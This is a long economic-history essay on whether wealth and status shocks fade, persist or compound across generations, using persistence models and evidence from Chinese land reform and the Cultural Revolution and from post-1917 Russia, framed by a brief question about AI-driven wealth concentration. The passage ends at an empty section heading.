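# Do redistributive shocks fade, last or compound? Evidence from expropriations, revolutions and hyperinflations, and what it implies for AI

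## What fading, lasting and compounding effects are, and how they are measured

A redistributive shock is an abrupt transfer or destruction of wealth or power. Governments cause many of these shocks by expropriating landowners, selling off state industries or printing money until savings are worthless, while conquest and revolution cause others. Historians and economists have followed the families on both sides, in some cases for centuries, to find out what happened to the gap that the shock opened or closed. The gap may shrink until the descendants of winners and losers are indistinguishable, stay about the same size, or grow.

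Whether redistributive shocks fade, last or compound matters for AI because machines that can do most human work could move a great deal of wealth and power to their owners. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but that the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences.

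A shock can be called "one-off" because it happens once or because its effect goes away, but a shock that happens once can easily have a lasting effect. Inheritances are an everyday example. Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, compared Swedes of the same birth year who lost a parent at different ages. They found that the average heir used up the inheritance within a decade, while wealthy heirs kept theirs almost intact. Both groups drew on the money at a similar pace, but wealthy heirs earned enough on it to cover what they withdrew, while the others spent down the principal. The effect of the same kind of event therefore faded for some families and lasted for others.

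### The persistence rate

A single equation covers all three outcomes. Let x(t) be a group's relative advantage in generation t, meaning how far its average wealth, income or schooling lies above that of the whole population (or below it, if x is negative). Then

x(t+1) = ρ · x(t)

where ρ, the persistence rate, is the fraction of the advantage that passes to the next generation. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the effect fades. If ρ is 1, it lasts: a group with an extra 1% of the world's resources still has its extra 1% generations later. If ρ is above 1, the effect compounds, because having more makes it easier to gain more. The time an advantage takes to halve is ln(0.5)/ln(ρ) generations, and the time it takes to double, when ρ exceeds 1, is ln(2)/ln(ρ). Suppose a shock leaves one group 40 points ahead of the average on some scale:

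| Persistence rate | Gap after 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 1.3 | halves in 1 generation |
| 0.75 | 30 | 16.9 | 9.5 | halves in about 2.4 generations |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | never does either |
| 1.1 | 44 | 53.2 | 64.4 | doubles in about 7.3 generations |

Both fading and compounding can be slow. At thirty years to a generation, a rate of 0.75 means that the gap takes about seventy years to halve, and nearly two-fifths of it remains after a century. With two or three generations of patchy records, a researcher would struggle to tell a compounding rate of 1.1 from a rate of 1. A rate above 1 can't last forever, because no group can own more than everything there is.

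The equation also leaves out later shocks to the group, though these often occur. Suppose ρ is 0.5 but discriminatory laws set the same group back by another 10 points in every generation. The gap then settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points and stays there as long as the laws do. This looks like a lasting effect of the original shock, even though the effect of each shock halves every generation. A historian who finds a gap a century later therefore has to check whether the group suffered further shocks in the meantime.

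### Who is on top, and how far above the rest

The persistence rate describes the fortunes of particular families or groups. How unequal the society is as a whole is a separate matter, and either can change without the other. Take five families who own 100 units of wealth between them:

| Family | Before | After a swap | After a levelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 20 |
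| C | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 12 |

In the swap, every fortune changes hands. Family A falls from first place to last, and B takes over at the top. The richest family still owns 60% of everything, so the distribution of wealth is unchanged, as is any measure of inequality. The levelling cuts the top family's share by a third but keeps all the families in the same order. A revolution that replaced one landlord class with another would resemble the swap, while a tax that took more from the rich and handed out the proceeds would be more like the levelling.

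Real societies mix the two. The share of American wealth held by the 400 richest households rose steeply after 1983, even though few households stayed in that group. Gomez found in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016, revised 2019) that fewer than a tenth of the households on the 1983 *Forbes* list of the 400 richest were still there in 2017. Gomez split the growth of the top share into two parts. The wealth of households already at the top grew faster than the economy, which added 1.9% a year to the top share, and newcomers who displaced poorer members of the list added another 2.3% a year. In the published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023), Gomez counted deaths and population growth separately and still attributed half of the recent rise to people moving in and out of the top.

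The answer also depends on whether one counts individuals or families. Zheng (2021) reports that 20% of those on the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list. This is still a small minority, but it is about twice the figure for households and more relevant to a question about generations.

Wealth, income, education and political office are linked loosely enough that a shock can reduce one without reducing the others. Landowners whose land is confiscated lose wealth but keep their education. A Soviet factory director had power over a plant that he did not own and could not bequeath. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* says that education and income push voters towards different parties in today's Western democracies. Many teachers and nurses have high degrees and fairly low incomes, while many self-employed people have the reverse. Wealth is also more concentrated than income: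 Nekoei and Seim note that the richest 1% have a larger share of wealth than of income in every country with reliable data.

So an old elite may regain its advantage in schooling without regaining its land. One kind of advantage can also lead to another. In France and South Korea, for example, the richest tenth of citizens supply most political donations, according to the World Inequality Lab, and donations are one way to turn money into power. A study that measures only wealth can therefore miss an elite that has turned its wealth into another kind of advantage.

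### Why a stripped family can recover and a windfall can vanish

*Multigenerational Inequality* (Stuhler 2025) reviewed the studies that have followed families for three generations or more. Most of them found more persistence than one would predict by measuring ρ between parents and children and multiplying it across generations. Under that method, a correlation of 0.45 between parents' and children's incomes would become 0.20 between grandparents and grandchildren and 0.09 a generation later. The economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes reasoned in this way in 1986 when they made their well-known prediction that almost all the earnings advantages of ancestors disappear within three generations.

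One explanation, which Stuhler sets out formally, has two layers. What a researcher can measure, such as income, reflects something underlying plus luck or circumstance:

measured status = a · (underlying status) + luck

underlying status of the child = λ · (underlying status of the parent) + chance

Underlying status is whatever a family passes on besides measured wealth, such as skills, values and connections. Parents pass on only underlying status, so luck in one generation, good or bad, does not carry over to the next. If both kinds of status are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1, the parent–child correlation in measured status is a²λ, the grandparent–grandchild correlation is a²λ², and so on. The factor a² appears once however many generations pass, because only luck in the two generations being compared weakens the correlation.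 In Stuhler's worked example, a is 0.8 and λ is 0.7. The parent–child correlation is then 0.45, as above, but the correlation takes six generations rather than three to fall below 0.1.

The same numbers can be applied to a confiscation. Suppose a landowner has an underlying status of 2, far above average. A revolution seizes the land and bars the family from school, so the landowner's children have a measured status of 0 or lower, but their underlying status is still about 1.4 (0.7 × 2). If the barriers come down before the grandchildren grow up, the grandchildren will have an underlying status of about 1 and can expect a measured status of about 0.8. An observer who knew only their parents' measured status would not have predicted this recovery.

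If an average man wins a fortune in a lottery, his measured status rises to 2 but his underlying status stays at 0. On this model, his children's expected status is therefore 0.

*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) tells the story of Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather was a rich landlord in southern China and lost everything in the Communist Revolution. Huang's father had no inheritance or formal schooling, and scraped a living from persimmon oil. Huang collected trash as a small child, but later founded an electronics retailer and became one of the richest men in mainland China. One career proves little, but survey data in the same study show a milder recovery across the country. By 2010, grandchildren of the pre-revolution elite earned 16% more than other people.

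Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, traced the families of men who entered an 1832 land lottery in the US state of Georgia. Eighteen years later, the winners were about $748 richer than the losers, more than five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. The winners' sons ended up no wealthier or more literate than the losers' sons.

Stuhler's review cites estimates of λ of about 0.6 for Germany and an average of 0.66 across 28 European countries. At those rates, an underlying advantage would halve in between one and two generations. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who works largely from rare surnames, proposed that λ is about 0.75 in every country and every period. Sebastian Braun and Jan Stuhler tested this on German families in *The Transmission of Inequality Across Multiple Generations* and rejected the universal rate, although the two-layer model itself fitted their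 data well.

The model leaves out wealth that passes directly from parent to child, which is a serious omission for large fortunes. Studies in Sweden, Denmark and the United States find that grandparents' wealth predicts grandchildren's wealth even among people whose parents were equally rich. The model also assumes that money never changes underlying status. Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026) note in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* that lottery wins seem to have limited effects on the next generation, but that research on cash transfers finds more positive ones. Rival explanations for the long persistence include direct help from grandparents and poverty traps that hold some families down while others move freely. Stuhler finds no consensus on which explanation is right. Many apparent grandparent effects shrink, some to almost nothing, once researchers have good information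 on both parents, which fits the two-layer account without proving it.

A single λ is probably too simple as well, because families pass on several traits at once and some fade faster than others. Suppose one trait accounts for 30% of the differences in income and is passed on at a rate of 0.9 per generation, while another accounts for 70% and is passed on at 0.5. Fading then slows over time, because the more durable trait accounts for less than half of the resemblance between parents and children but about four-fifths of the resemblance across four generations.

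Del Pizzo and colleagues found signs of this in Swedish tax records. Sons kept on average 23% of their fathers' advantage in the earnings ranking. They kept 46% of the part associated with the region where the father lived, but only 19% of the part that education, occupation, region and country of birth could not explain, much of which was presumably luck. The long-run effect of a shock should therefore depend on what people lose. Seizing a community's bank balances and driving it out of the capital city may cause equal losses in the first year but very different losses by the third generation.

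### Measuring the effects

Researchers usually measure the shape of a distribution with a top share, which is the fraction of total wealth owned by a group such as the richest 1%. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest 10% of the world's people own three-quarters of all wealth, and that the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. A top share doesn't show who the richest people are, so it would not change after the swap in the five-family example.

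Results can also depend on when an effect is measured. Nekoei and Seim found that inheritances at first reduced top wealth shares in Sweden, because they were large compared with what ordinary heirs already had, but that the effect reversed within a decade as those heirs used up their money. Measuring only the first two years would have given the wrong sign for the long-run effect. Whole economies may take far longer to adjust. In *Who is in equilibrium?*, Astuti (2024) estimated from Italian data that a wealth distribution takes much longer to settle than the usual time between shocks.

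Economists often use a rank-rank slope to follow the holders. They rank parents among parents and children among children, then fit a straight line that predicts the child's rank from the parent's. A slope of 0.23, the Swedish figure, means that a father ten places higher in a ranking of a hundred has a son who is, on average, 2.3 places higher. In the five-family example, the slope between "before" and "after" is 0 for the swap, which leaves the top share unchanged, and 1 for the levelling, which lowers the top share but keeps the families in the same order.

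Using ranks prevents one billionaire from distorting the result, but it also hides compounding. A family in first place stays there whether its lead doubles or halves, and the slope cannot exceed 1 when no two families tie. Evidence of compounding therefore has to come from amounts or shares. Ties are also a problem, for instance where a land reform has left thousands of households with identical plots. Denis Chetverikov and Daniel Wilhelm showed in *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions* (2023) that results can change with how a researcher breaks ties, and that the commonly used margins of error are invalid.

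Neither tool identifies causes. To do that, researchers look for a rule that treated nearly identical cases differently. In 1980 the military government of El Salvador turned the estates of owners with more than 500 hectares in total into cooperatives and left smaller owners alone. *Cooperative Property Rights and Development* (Montero 2021) compares properties whose owners were just above and just below that threshold. An owner with 510 hectares and one with 490 were presumably much alike before the reform, so if their former properties differ decades later, the reform is the likely reason.

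The comparison fails if owners saw the rule coming and split their holdings to get under the cutoff, so researchers check whether unusually many owners fall just below it. The comparison also cannot show what expropriation did to the largest landowners, who were far above the cutoff, or what the reform did to the country as a whole, since people on both sides of the cutoff lived through the same politics.

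### Where the evidence can go wrong

Studies that trace people through historical records tend to miss those who died early or had no children. To find men who had been eligible for the Georgia lottery, Bleakley and Ferrie had to search the 1850 census for men with a child born in Georgia around the time of the draw. Men who had died by then or never had children are missing. Because the draw was random, this should have removed winners and losers at about the same rate, which limits the bias. Deaths in a revolution may not be spread so evenly. If the most prominent families were the most likely to be killed, the descendants surveyed today come mostly from less prominent elite families, and their outcomes may not be representative of the elite as a whole.

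Emigrants drop out in the same way, because a national survey taken three generations after a revolution does not include the grandchildren of those who fled abroad. If the ablest and best connected left, the old elite will seem to have faded even though part of it is flourishing abroad. If the poorest of the old elite left, the survey will overstate how well the elite's descendants have done.

A family that buried its gold or signed its land over to a cousin can appear to recover wealth it never lost, so its later prosperity can be explained without appealing to underlying status. Researchers can sometimes test for hidden wealth indirectly. Alesina and colleagues point out that China's former landed elite was more likely than other people to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961, which would be unlikely if it had secret reserves. They also examined selective killing and selective migration,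 and concluded that neither was likely to explain the recovery they found.

The most common weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Bleakley and Ferrie compared the winners of the lottery in nineteenth-century Georgia with the losers, and found that the winners' children were no more likely to attend school. Richer fathers there were much more likely to send their children to school, so anyone who had followed only the winners would have seen that link and naturally credited the prize.

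## China: land reform, the Cultural Revolution and the grandchildren of the old elite

The Chinese Communist Party went further than most revolutionary governments in trying to permanently strip an elite of its advantages. Around 1950 it took the land of landlords and rich peasants. Within a few years it had ended private ownership of farmland, and from 1966 it kept many of those families' children out of secondary schools and universities. It also gave every family a hereditary class label. Because most people could still report their family's label decades later, researchers can compare the old elite's descendants with neighbours of the same age, which few other revolutions allow.

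### What the old elite lost

Land reform ran from 1947 to 1953. Local committees sorted rural households into landlords, rich peasants, middle peasants, poor peasants and hired labourers, mainly by how much land they held. The committees then confiscated land, cattle and tools from landlords and rich peasants, who made up about 6% of the rural population, and shared them out among the rest. Alesina and colleagues cite an estimate that the recipients gained 43% of all the farmland in China.

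Most of the landlords who lost land in the reform were more like prosperous farmers than plantation owners. Landlord households owned about 6 acres per person on average, roughly six times as much as poor peasants, and many worked their own fields.

Alesina and colleagues digitized land records from county gazetteers, official local histories published in the 1990s, and found usable figures for 639 of 1,434 rural counties. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. In the average county, the coefficient for land fell from 0.5 to about 0.1 within five years. Much of the remaining inequality arose because redistribution overshot, leaving landlords with slightly less land than poor peasants in about two-thirds of counties.

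The peasants did not own their new plots for long, because collectivization ended private rights to land and farm equipment between 1952 and 1957. Poor families kept the better position relative to landlords that the reform had given them, but not property they could sell or bequeath.

The class labels lasted much longer. Treiman and Walder (2018), in *The Impact of Class Labels on Life Chances in China*, describe how officials based each family's label on its economic position before 1949 and its politics. "Good" labels went to poor peasants and workers, and to the families of people who had joined the Party or the Red Army before its victory. Landlords, rich peasants, capitalists and supporters of the defeated Nationalists received "bad" labels, while middle peasants, teachers and clerks fell in between. Children took their father's label, so a landlord's child born in poverty after the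 confiscation still counted as a landlord and faced discrimination in education, jobs and admission to the Party. The Soviet Union had tried a similar system in the 1920s but dropped it within a few years as unworkable. China enforced its system for about three decades. It formally lifted the stigma from many bad labels in 1979, but schools kept asking pupils for their label until 1987.

During the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), the government set out to stop the old elite from passing on its status through education. Almost all senior high schools and colleges closed between 1966 and 1968, and most universities stayed shut until 1972. Those that still admitted students chose them mainly by class label and political record. The old elite suffered one large confiscation and then a long series of smaller setbacks, most of which ended within a few years of 1978, when the Party began its market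 reforms.

### Three generations compared

The China Family Panel Studies, a national survey run from Peking University, asked people in 2010 which label their family had received. Alesina and colleagues used answers from 26,400 adults in rural counties, about 5% of whom came from landlord or rich-peasant families. In 94% of households every member gave the same label, which suggests that few people had forgotten or invented theirs. The researchers divided respondents by age into grandparents born before 1940, parents born from 1940 to 1965, and grandchildren born from 1966 to 1990. These groups do not link grandparents to their own children and grandchildren.

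Among people born between 1930 and 1947, those from elite families were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to have finished secondary school, at a time when fewer than 10% of rural people completed even junior secondary school. This lead shrank among people who reached university age after the Cultural Revolution began, and it became a deficit for those born after 1955. The table compares the parents and grandchildren from elite families with other people of the same birth year in the same county.

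| | Parents (born 1940–65) | Grandchildren (born 1966–90) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income in 2010 | 18% lower | 16% higher |
| Finished secondary school | 2.6 points less likely | 4.1 points more likely |
| Years of schooling | no clear difference | 0.75 years more (11%) |
| Mathematics test | no clear difference | better |
| Reading test | better | better |
| Self-employed or an employer | 2.7 points more likely | 4.6 points more likely |

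The parents' incomes are from 2010, about three decades after official discrimination began to end. People who missed out on schooling and good jobs in their youth had still not caught up by late middle age, even when retired people are excluded. The damage lasted most of a lifetime for those it hit directly, but their children overtook the neighbours.

There is reasonable evidence that the grandchildren of the old elite earn more, but the survey estimate is too imprecise to establish how much more. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) put the lead at 17% in the April 2020 draft of *Persistence through Revolutions*. Alesina and colleagues gave 16 to 17% that August and 16.4%, or 1,912 yuan a year, in March 2021. The margin of error is a bigger concern than these small revisions, since a standard error of 855 yuan implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to about 31%.

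The timing supports the idea that discrimination had held the families back. The income lead is larger among younger people, especially those who started work after 1978 and so spent their whole careers in a partly market economy.

Treiman and Walder found signs of the same recovery in a separate 1996 survey of 6,090 people from both cities and villages. Households with bad labels already had significantly higher incomes than those with worker or poor-peasant labels, which were by far the poorest group. People with bad labels who finished high school were also at no disadvantage in getting into university.

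People with bad labels regained political power much less than income, if at all. Only 6% of them belonged to the Party, against 20% of people from revolutionary families, and they were much less likely than workers' children to become cadres, the officials and managers who ran the state and its enterprises. Treiman and Walder found no significant change in this exclusion after 1979, though their sample contained too few people with bad labels to rule out a modest improvement.

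*The long-term impact of the communist revolution on social stratification in contemporary China* (Xie and Zhang, 2019) also found that the revolution's effects weakened with time. They were largest for people born immediately after it and smaller for those born recently.

### What the families passed on

The grandchildren did not inherit land, and their parents had no advantage in formal schooling to pass on. In the two-layer model, the revolutions had pushed the parents' measured status below average. What, then, kept up their underlying status?

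Teaching at home is probably part of the explanation. The parents from elite families were less likely than their peers to finish secondary school, but they did as well in mathematics, and their lead in reading was as large as two extra years of schooling would normally produce. Alesina and colleagues infer that these families taught their children things that the schools would not teach them.

Families also seem to have passed on attitudes to work. The grandchildren agreed more strongly than their peers that hard work determines success. They reported working 0.6 hours more on weekdays, about 10% above the average, and having 0.8 hours less leisure at weekends. If pay is proportional to hours, the extra weekday work alone would account for more than half of a 16% income lead. Higher earnings do not seem to have caused these attitudes, because adolescents from elite families held them before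 finishing secondary school. The parents' generation also worked long hours but did not express a stronger belief in hard work. Alesina and colleagues suggest that people who had lived through the campaigns against "bourgeois" values may still have been reluctant to voice them.

The difference in attitudes was largest among grandchildren who lived with their parents, and almost vanished among those whose parents had died. The second comparison is more informative, because people can choose whether to live with their parents but not when their parents die. It suggests that the attitudes spread mainly through daily contact rather than genes. The test didn't cover income, so inherited ability could still explain part of the gap in earnings.

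When Alesina and colleagues adjusted for differences in values and attitudes, the income lead fell by 75%. This doesn't show that values caused three-quarters of the lead, because the survey measured attitudes and income at about the same time, and something else, such as a well-read household, could have produced both. The researchers also advise caution about this calculation.

Relatives beyond the household may also have helped. In much of rural China, families with a common surname form clans that cooperate, share resources and pay for local services. The income lead was larger where a few surnames dominated, which is a sign of strong clans. A one-standard-deviation increase in surname concentration was associated with a lead about 31% larger. That estimate is only marginally significant, but it fits with the finding that the old elite's grandchildren were still more likely than other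 people to marry one another.

A much earlier upheaval in China may have followed a similar course. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that elite families persisted through the collapse of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time afterwards. Families more exposed to the destruction appear to have turned towards civil service careers, which required passing examinations, and to have handed down the habit of study more strongly. The grandchildren of Communist China's landlords likewise put more weight on education than their peers, and spent less on housing. Families that lose property may learn to invest in things nobody can confiscate, although neither study proves this was the motive.

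### Hidden wealth, migration and killing

The simpler explanation, that the confiscation was incomplete, is unlikely in the countryside because collectivization meant that a landlord who had kept a field off the books in 1950 could no longer claim it by 1957. The villages did not give the property back later either. When they divided up the collectives' equipment from 1981 onwards, they mostly used lotteries or auctions. Some urban families recovered houses in the early 1990s, but they are not in the rural sample.

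Money from richer relatives elsewhere does not explain the lead. About 12% of the grandchildren's generation received transfers from relatives outside the household, and people from elite families were slightly less likely to receive them. Alesina and colleagues also did not find that the old elite's descendants had moved more often than others, or to better-paid places. Educated people were more likely to leave their home county, so the survey may have missed some of the most successful grandchildren and understated the lead.

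Alesina and colleagues are less convincing on selective killing, which could make the survivors' descendants look unusually successful. They found no relationship between how unequal a county had been and how severe the violence was there. But only 67 counties recorded numbers for the land reform's violence, and comparing counties cannot show who died within each one. Their better argument is that most landlords and rich peasants survived, which limits how much selection there could have been.

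The sample probably overstates how much schooling the oldest generation had, because the 1,396 members surveyed were at least 70 and educated people tend to live longer. This would distort the gap between elite and other families only if the link between education and survival were stronger in one group than in the other.

### How much of the advantage came back

Alesina and colleagues find that someone whose grandparents were in the top tenth has a 14.5% chance of being there too, compared with 10% if origins made no difference. The gap of 1,912 yuan is also small, at about a fifteenth of a standard deviation of income. Family background of this kind is therefore a poor guide to any one person's income, even though it shifts the average.

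The same calculation gives 14.1% for the United States, 13.0% for Russia, 11.1% for Canada and 10.1% for Taiwan, and Alesina and colleagues conclude that the revolutions did not make China much more mobile than countries that never had one. The comparison is shaky because they derived the Chinese figure from the income gap between families with and without elite labels, rather than by counting who stayed in the top tenth. For the other countries, they extrapolated from two generations to a third, which usually understates persistence. If the true American figure were even half a percentage point higher, it would exceed China's.

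The schooling figures allow a rougher comparison over time. The elite's lead in finishing secondary school was about 10 percentage points for people born between 1930 and 1947, and 4.1 points for the grandchildren. If the two figures are on the same scale, about 40% of the lead remained after two generations, a persistence rate of 0.64 per generation, which is close to estimates for underlying status in Europe. The true rate may be lower, because schooling had become far more common by the time the grandchildren grew up, which made a 4-point lead a smaller relative advantage.

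On this reading, the old elite's advantage faded at a fairly ordinary pace across the twentieth century. Discrimination hid the remaining advantage for one generation, and it reappeared when the discrimination ended. The revolutions may still have set these families back considerably. Genealogies suggest that Chinese society was quite immobile between 1300 and 1900, so without the confiscations the grandchildren's lead might have been much larger than 16%, though no survey can measure what it would have been.

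The evidence also comes from prosperous villagers and may not apply to the very rich. Many of the wealthiest families in Shanghai and other large cities left for Hong Kong or Taiwan with some of their assets, and a survey of rural mainland China leaves out both them and the urban capitalists who stayed. Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in the cities. Chen, Naidu, Yu and colleagues (2015), whose work Alesina and colleagues cite, found that parents' education mattered little for urban people who grew up during the Cultural Revolution, but a great deal again for those who grew up after it.

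### The Communist elite

The new elite created by the revolution included people from prosperous families. Educated sons of such families in the countryside founded and led the Communist Party, and many more students from similar backgrounds joined during the war against Japan. Anyone who had joined before 1949 received a revolutionary label, whatever their parents had owned. Treiman and Walder found that people with these labels were more likely than those with worker or poor-peasant labels to come from families that had owned a business, rented out land or hired farm workers. Surveys that identify the old elite by its bad labels count these families as part of the new elite, and therefore exaggerate how completely the revolution replaced the people at the top.

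After 1949 the old elite and households with a Party member remained largely separate. Alesina and colleagues report a correlation of −0.9 between membership of the two groups. That figure can only describe people who belong to one group or the other, because each group is about a twentieth of the rural population, and the correlation across the whole population would be about −0.06 even with no overlap.

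By 2010, people of the grandchildren's generation in Party households earned 23.2% more than others, against 16.4% for descendants of the old elite. The margins of error overlap, so the two leads could be equal, but they seem to have different origins. The Party households did not work longer hours or believe more strongly in hard work, and their lead was no larger where clans were strong. Alesina and colleagues suggest that it came from better access to jobs in the public sector and state-owned companies.

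A Party household in that survey is one with a living Party member, who may have joined recently. These households may have higher incomes because membership brings benefits or because the Party recruits capable people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone inherited an advantage from the revolution. Treiman and Walder use class labels, which are better evidence of inherited advantage because they record what a family did before 1949. In 1996, people from revolutionary families had the highest incomes of any group. Their odds of becoming a cadre were more than seven times those of people from worker and poor-peasant families. Among people with similar parents, schooling and Party membership, the odds were still almost twice as high.

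Most of that advantage came through channels familiar from other countries. Revolutionary families were more likely to live in cities and to have educated parents, and 78% of the fathers were Party members. Their children went to better schools, which led to better jobs. Families rewarded politically in 1949 could therefore pass on a social advantage without any official preference for their children.

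The new elite also suffered a setback during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's supporters purged veteran officials and persecuted their children. Walder and Hu (2009) studied the urban part of the 1996 survey and found that revolutionary families' advantage shrank in those years, then recovered after the Party reversed the persecution. Liberalization thus helped the revolutionaries' descendants in government as well as the landlords' descendants in the market.

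By 1996, the new elite's advantage had therefore lasted for almost half a century. These surveys cannot show whether it was growing, because they compare odds and average incomes rather than tracking fortunes. They also include few grandchildren of the revolutionary generation, since in 61% of cases in the 1996 survey the respondent's father was already an adult in 1948.

### Private wealth since 1978

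The levelling of the 1950s did not last. In *Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015*, Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman (2019) combined national accounts, surveys and tax data to track wealth and income after the market reforms. The state's share of national wealth fell from about 70% in 1978 to 30% in 2015. Over the same period, the share of income going to the top tenth of earners rose from 27% to 41%. The wealthiest tenth's share of private wealth rose from about 40% in 1995 to 67% in 2015.

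Private farmland is the exception, because it never returned. The state and village collectives still own the land, and since 1982 households have had only rights to use it, which they can transfer only in limited ways. The new fortunes were in other assets, such as housing and companies, and grew more gradually than those created by Russia's mass privatization in the 1990s.

Neither the old elite's recovery nor the Communist elite's income lead shows who owns these fortunes. A difference of 16% or 23% in average pay is tiny compared with the gap between an ordinary household and the richest tenth, and household surveys seldom reach the very rich. Most of the wealth at the top could belong to families from neither elite, to well-connected Party families, or to a mixture.

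Alesina and colleagues found that the counties where land was most unequally distributed just before the reform were among the more equal in housing in 2000. Land and housing are different assets, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern held after they accounted for urbanization. People in the formerly unequal counties were also more likely to disagree strongly that an economy needs greater income inequality to thrive.

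## Russia after 1917: what the pre-revolutionary middle class kept

Historians know less about what became of the families dispossessed by Russia's revolution than about those dispossessed by China's. The Soviet state soon abandoned hereditary class labels, and people from disfavoured classes learned to hide their origins, so researchers cannot compare the old elite's grandchildren with their neighbours as directly as they can in China. The best Russian evidence is about middle-ranking townspeople rather than aristocrats, and it covers education, occupation and politics but not wealth.

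### The estates and the confiscations

Until 1917 Russian law sorted the tsar's subjects into hereditary estates, each with its own rights and duties. Lankina and Libman (2021), in *The Two-Pronged Middle Class*, give their sizes from the census of 1897:

| Estate | Share of population | Position before the revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobility | 1.5% | Landowners, who increasingly took up salaried professions after the serfs' emancipation in 1861 |
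| Clergy | 0.5% | Well educated, but restricted in private business |
| Merchants and honoured citizens | 0.5% | The wealthier townspeople |
| Meshchane | 10.7% | Ordinary townspeople, with rights to trade and own property in towns |
| Peasants | 77.1% | Mostly poor and illiterate, many of them serfs until 1861 |

Most of the rest were inorodtsy, a legal category for non-Russian peoples who lacked full rights, and a smaller number were Cossacks. Catherine the Great granted the meshchane their privileges in 1785, and peasants on private estates waited most of a century for comparable rights. Some meshchane were cobblers or ran a market stall, but Anton Chekhov, the writer and doctor, also registered as one when he enrolled at university. The empire had no universal public schooling, so families who could pay for a good school had a large early advantage. People could move between these groups,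 since a peasant who settled in town could become a meshchanin, and a meshchanin who grew rich could become a merchant.

The day after they seized power, the Bolsheviks abolished the landlords' ownership of land without compensation. Within ten months they had also nationalized the banks and large factories, repudiated the old state's bonds, abolished inheritance and taken over private buildings in the larger towns. Their 1918 constitution denied the vote to priests and to anyone who hired labour or lived on rent. Small private businesses were legal again for most of the 1920s, until Stalin closed them down. He also forced the peasants, who had divided up the landlords' fields, into collective farms.

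### How educated families held on

In *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*, Tomila Lankina argues that the educated estates lost their property but carried their social position into the Soviet professions. Parents passed on a habit of study and the expectation of a professional career, much as landlords' families did in China. Unlike the Chinese state, the Soviet state hired these people early on, because it could not industrialize with workers and peasants alone. Lenin made concessions to specialists trained under the old regime. Stalin turned these into formal privileges for white-collar professionals, and Brezhnev restored them after Khrushchev half-heartedly tried to remove them. The Bolsheviks also took over the empire's schools, universities and hospitals, where many of the old staff kept working.

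Educated families favoured medicine, academia and the arts, which allowed some independence and demanded less ideology than a Party career. The political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches notes in a review of *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* that museums also employed members of the old elite who were unwelcome elsewhere.

Much of Lankina's evidence comes from Samara, a city on the Volga where her family had lived. She used archives, family papers and interviews to follow prominent local families from the 1860s into the Soviet period. *Response to Comments on Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*, her reply to reviewers, describes how some people hid their backgrounds. Young people from educated families took manual jobs in the 1920s and 1930s to acquire proletarian credentials. Children of Muslim clergy in Tatar communities got acquaintances on the local soviet to certify them as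 peasants so that they could continue their studies. In the two-layer model, these people still had high underlying status despite their low measured status.

These histories show how a family could keep its standing, but not how many did, because families that emigrated, died out or became poor left fewer papers in Samara and fewer descendants to interview.

### Districts with many townspeople in 1897

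To look beyond Samara, Lankina and Libman matched census figures from 423 imperial districts to about 2,000 present-day ones, leaving out Moscow and St Petersburg. They tested whether places that had more meshchane in 1897 differed a century later. For some outcomes, they had figures only for whole regions.

| Outcome | Change associated with 10 points more meshchane in 1897 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
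| Residents with a university degree | 3 points more | District average 13% |
| Effective number of candidates, 1996 presidential election | 0.15 more | District average 3.3 |
| People willing to run their own business | 2.5 points more | Regions range from 3% to 22% |
| Press freedom index, 1999 | 0.06 to 0.11 higher | Regions range from 0.10 to 0.63 |

The effective number of candidates is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. An even split between two candidates gives 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2.

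When Lankina and Libman account for what the districts are like today, including how urban they are and how many doctors they have, the estimate for degrees falls by about 60% and the one for candidates by nearly half. This may be an overcorrection, because an educated middle class in 1897 could be the reason a district has more doctors today. Even so, the degree result is fragile, since by Lankina and Libman's own test, unmeasured differences between districts would eliminate it if they were only slightly more important than the measured ones.

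A bigger difficulty is that most people in these towns do not descend from the townspeople of 1897. By 1990 two-thirds of the Soviet population was urban, but only about one in six of those aged around 60 had been born in a town. A newcomer from a village could study at a university founded under the tsar and add to the district's count of graduates without having any meshchanin ancestors. The district results are therefore good evidence that places kept an advantage, but much weaker evidence that families did.

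The political results are even weaker evidence about families. Pop-Eleches doubts that they measure democracy at all, since the main challenger in 1996 was a Communist and two other leading candidates made authoritarian and nationalist appeals. The one genuine liberal, Grigory Yavlinsky, won about 7.5%. Lankina points instead to the 1995 parliamentary election, when Yavlinsky's party won between 5.3% and 5.7% in each of the three districts of Tolyatti, a new industrial city, but at least 6% in seven of the nine districts of nearby Samara. The gap is small, and factory workers may vote differently from office workers regardless of ancestry. Lankina and Libman also found that the link between meshchane and competitive voting was weaker and less robust in the 2012 presidential election.

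### What Russians report about their ancestors

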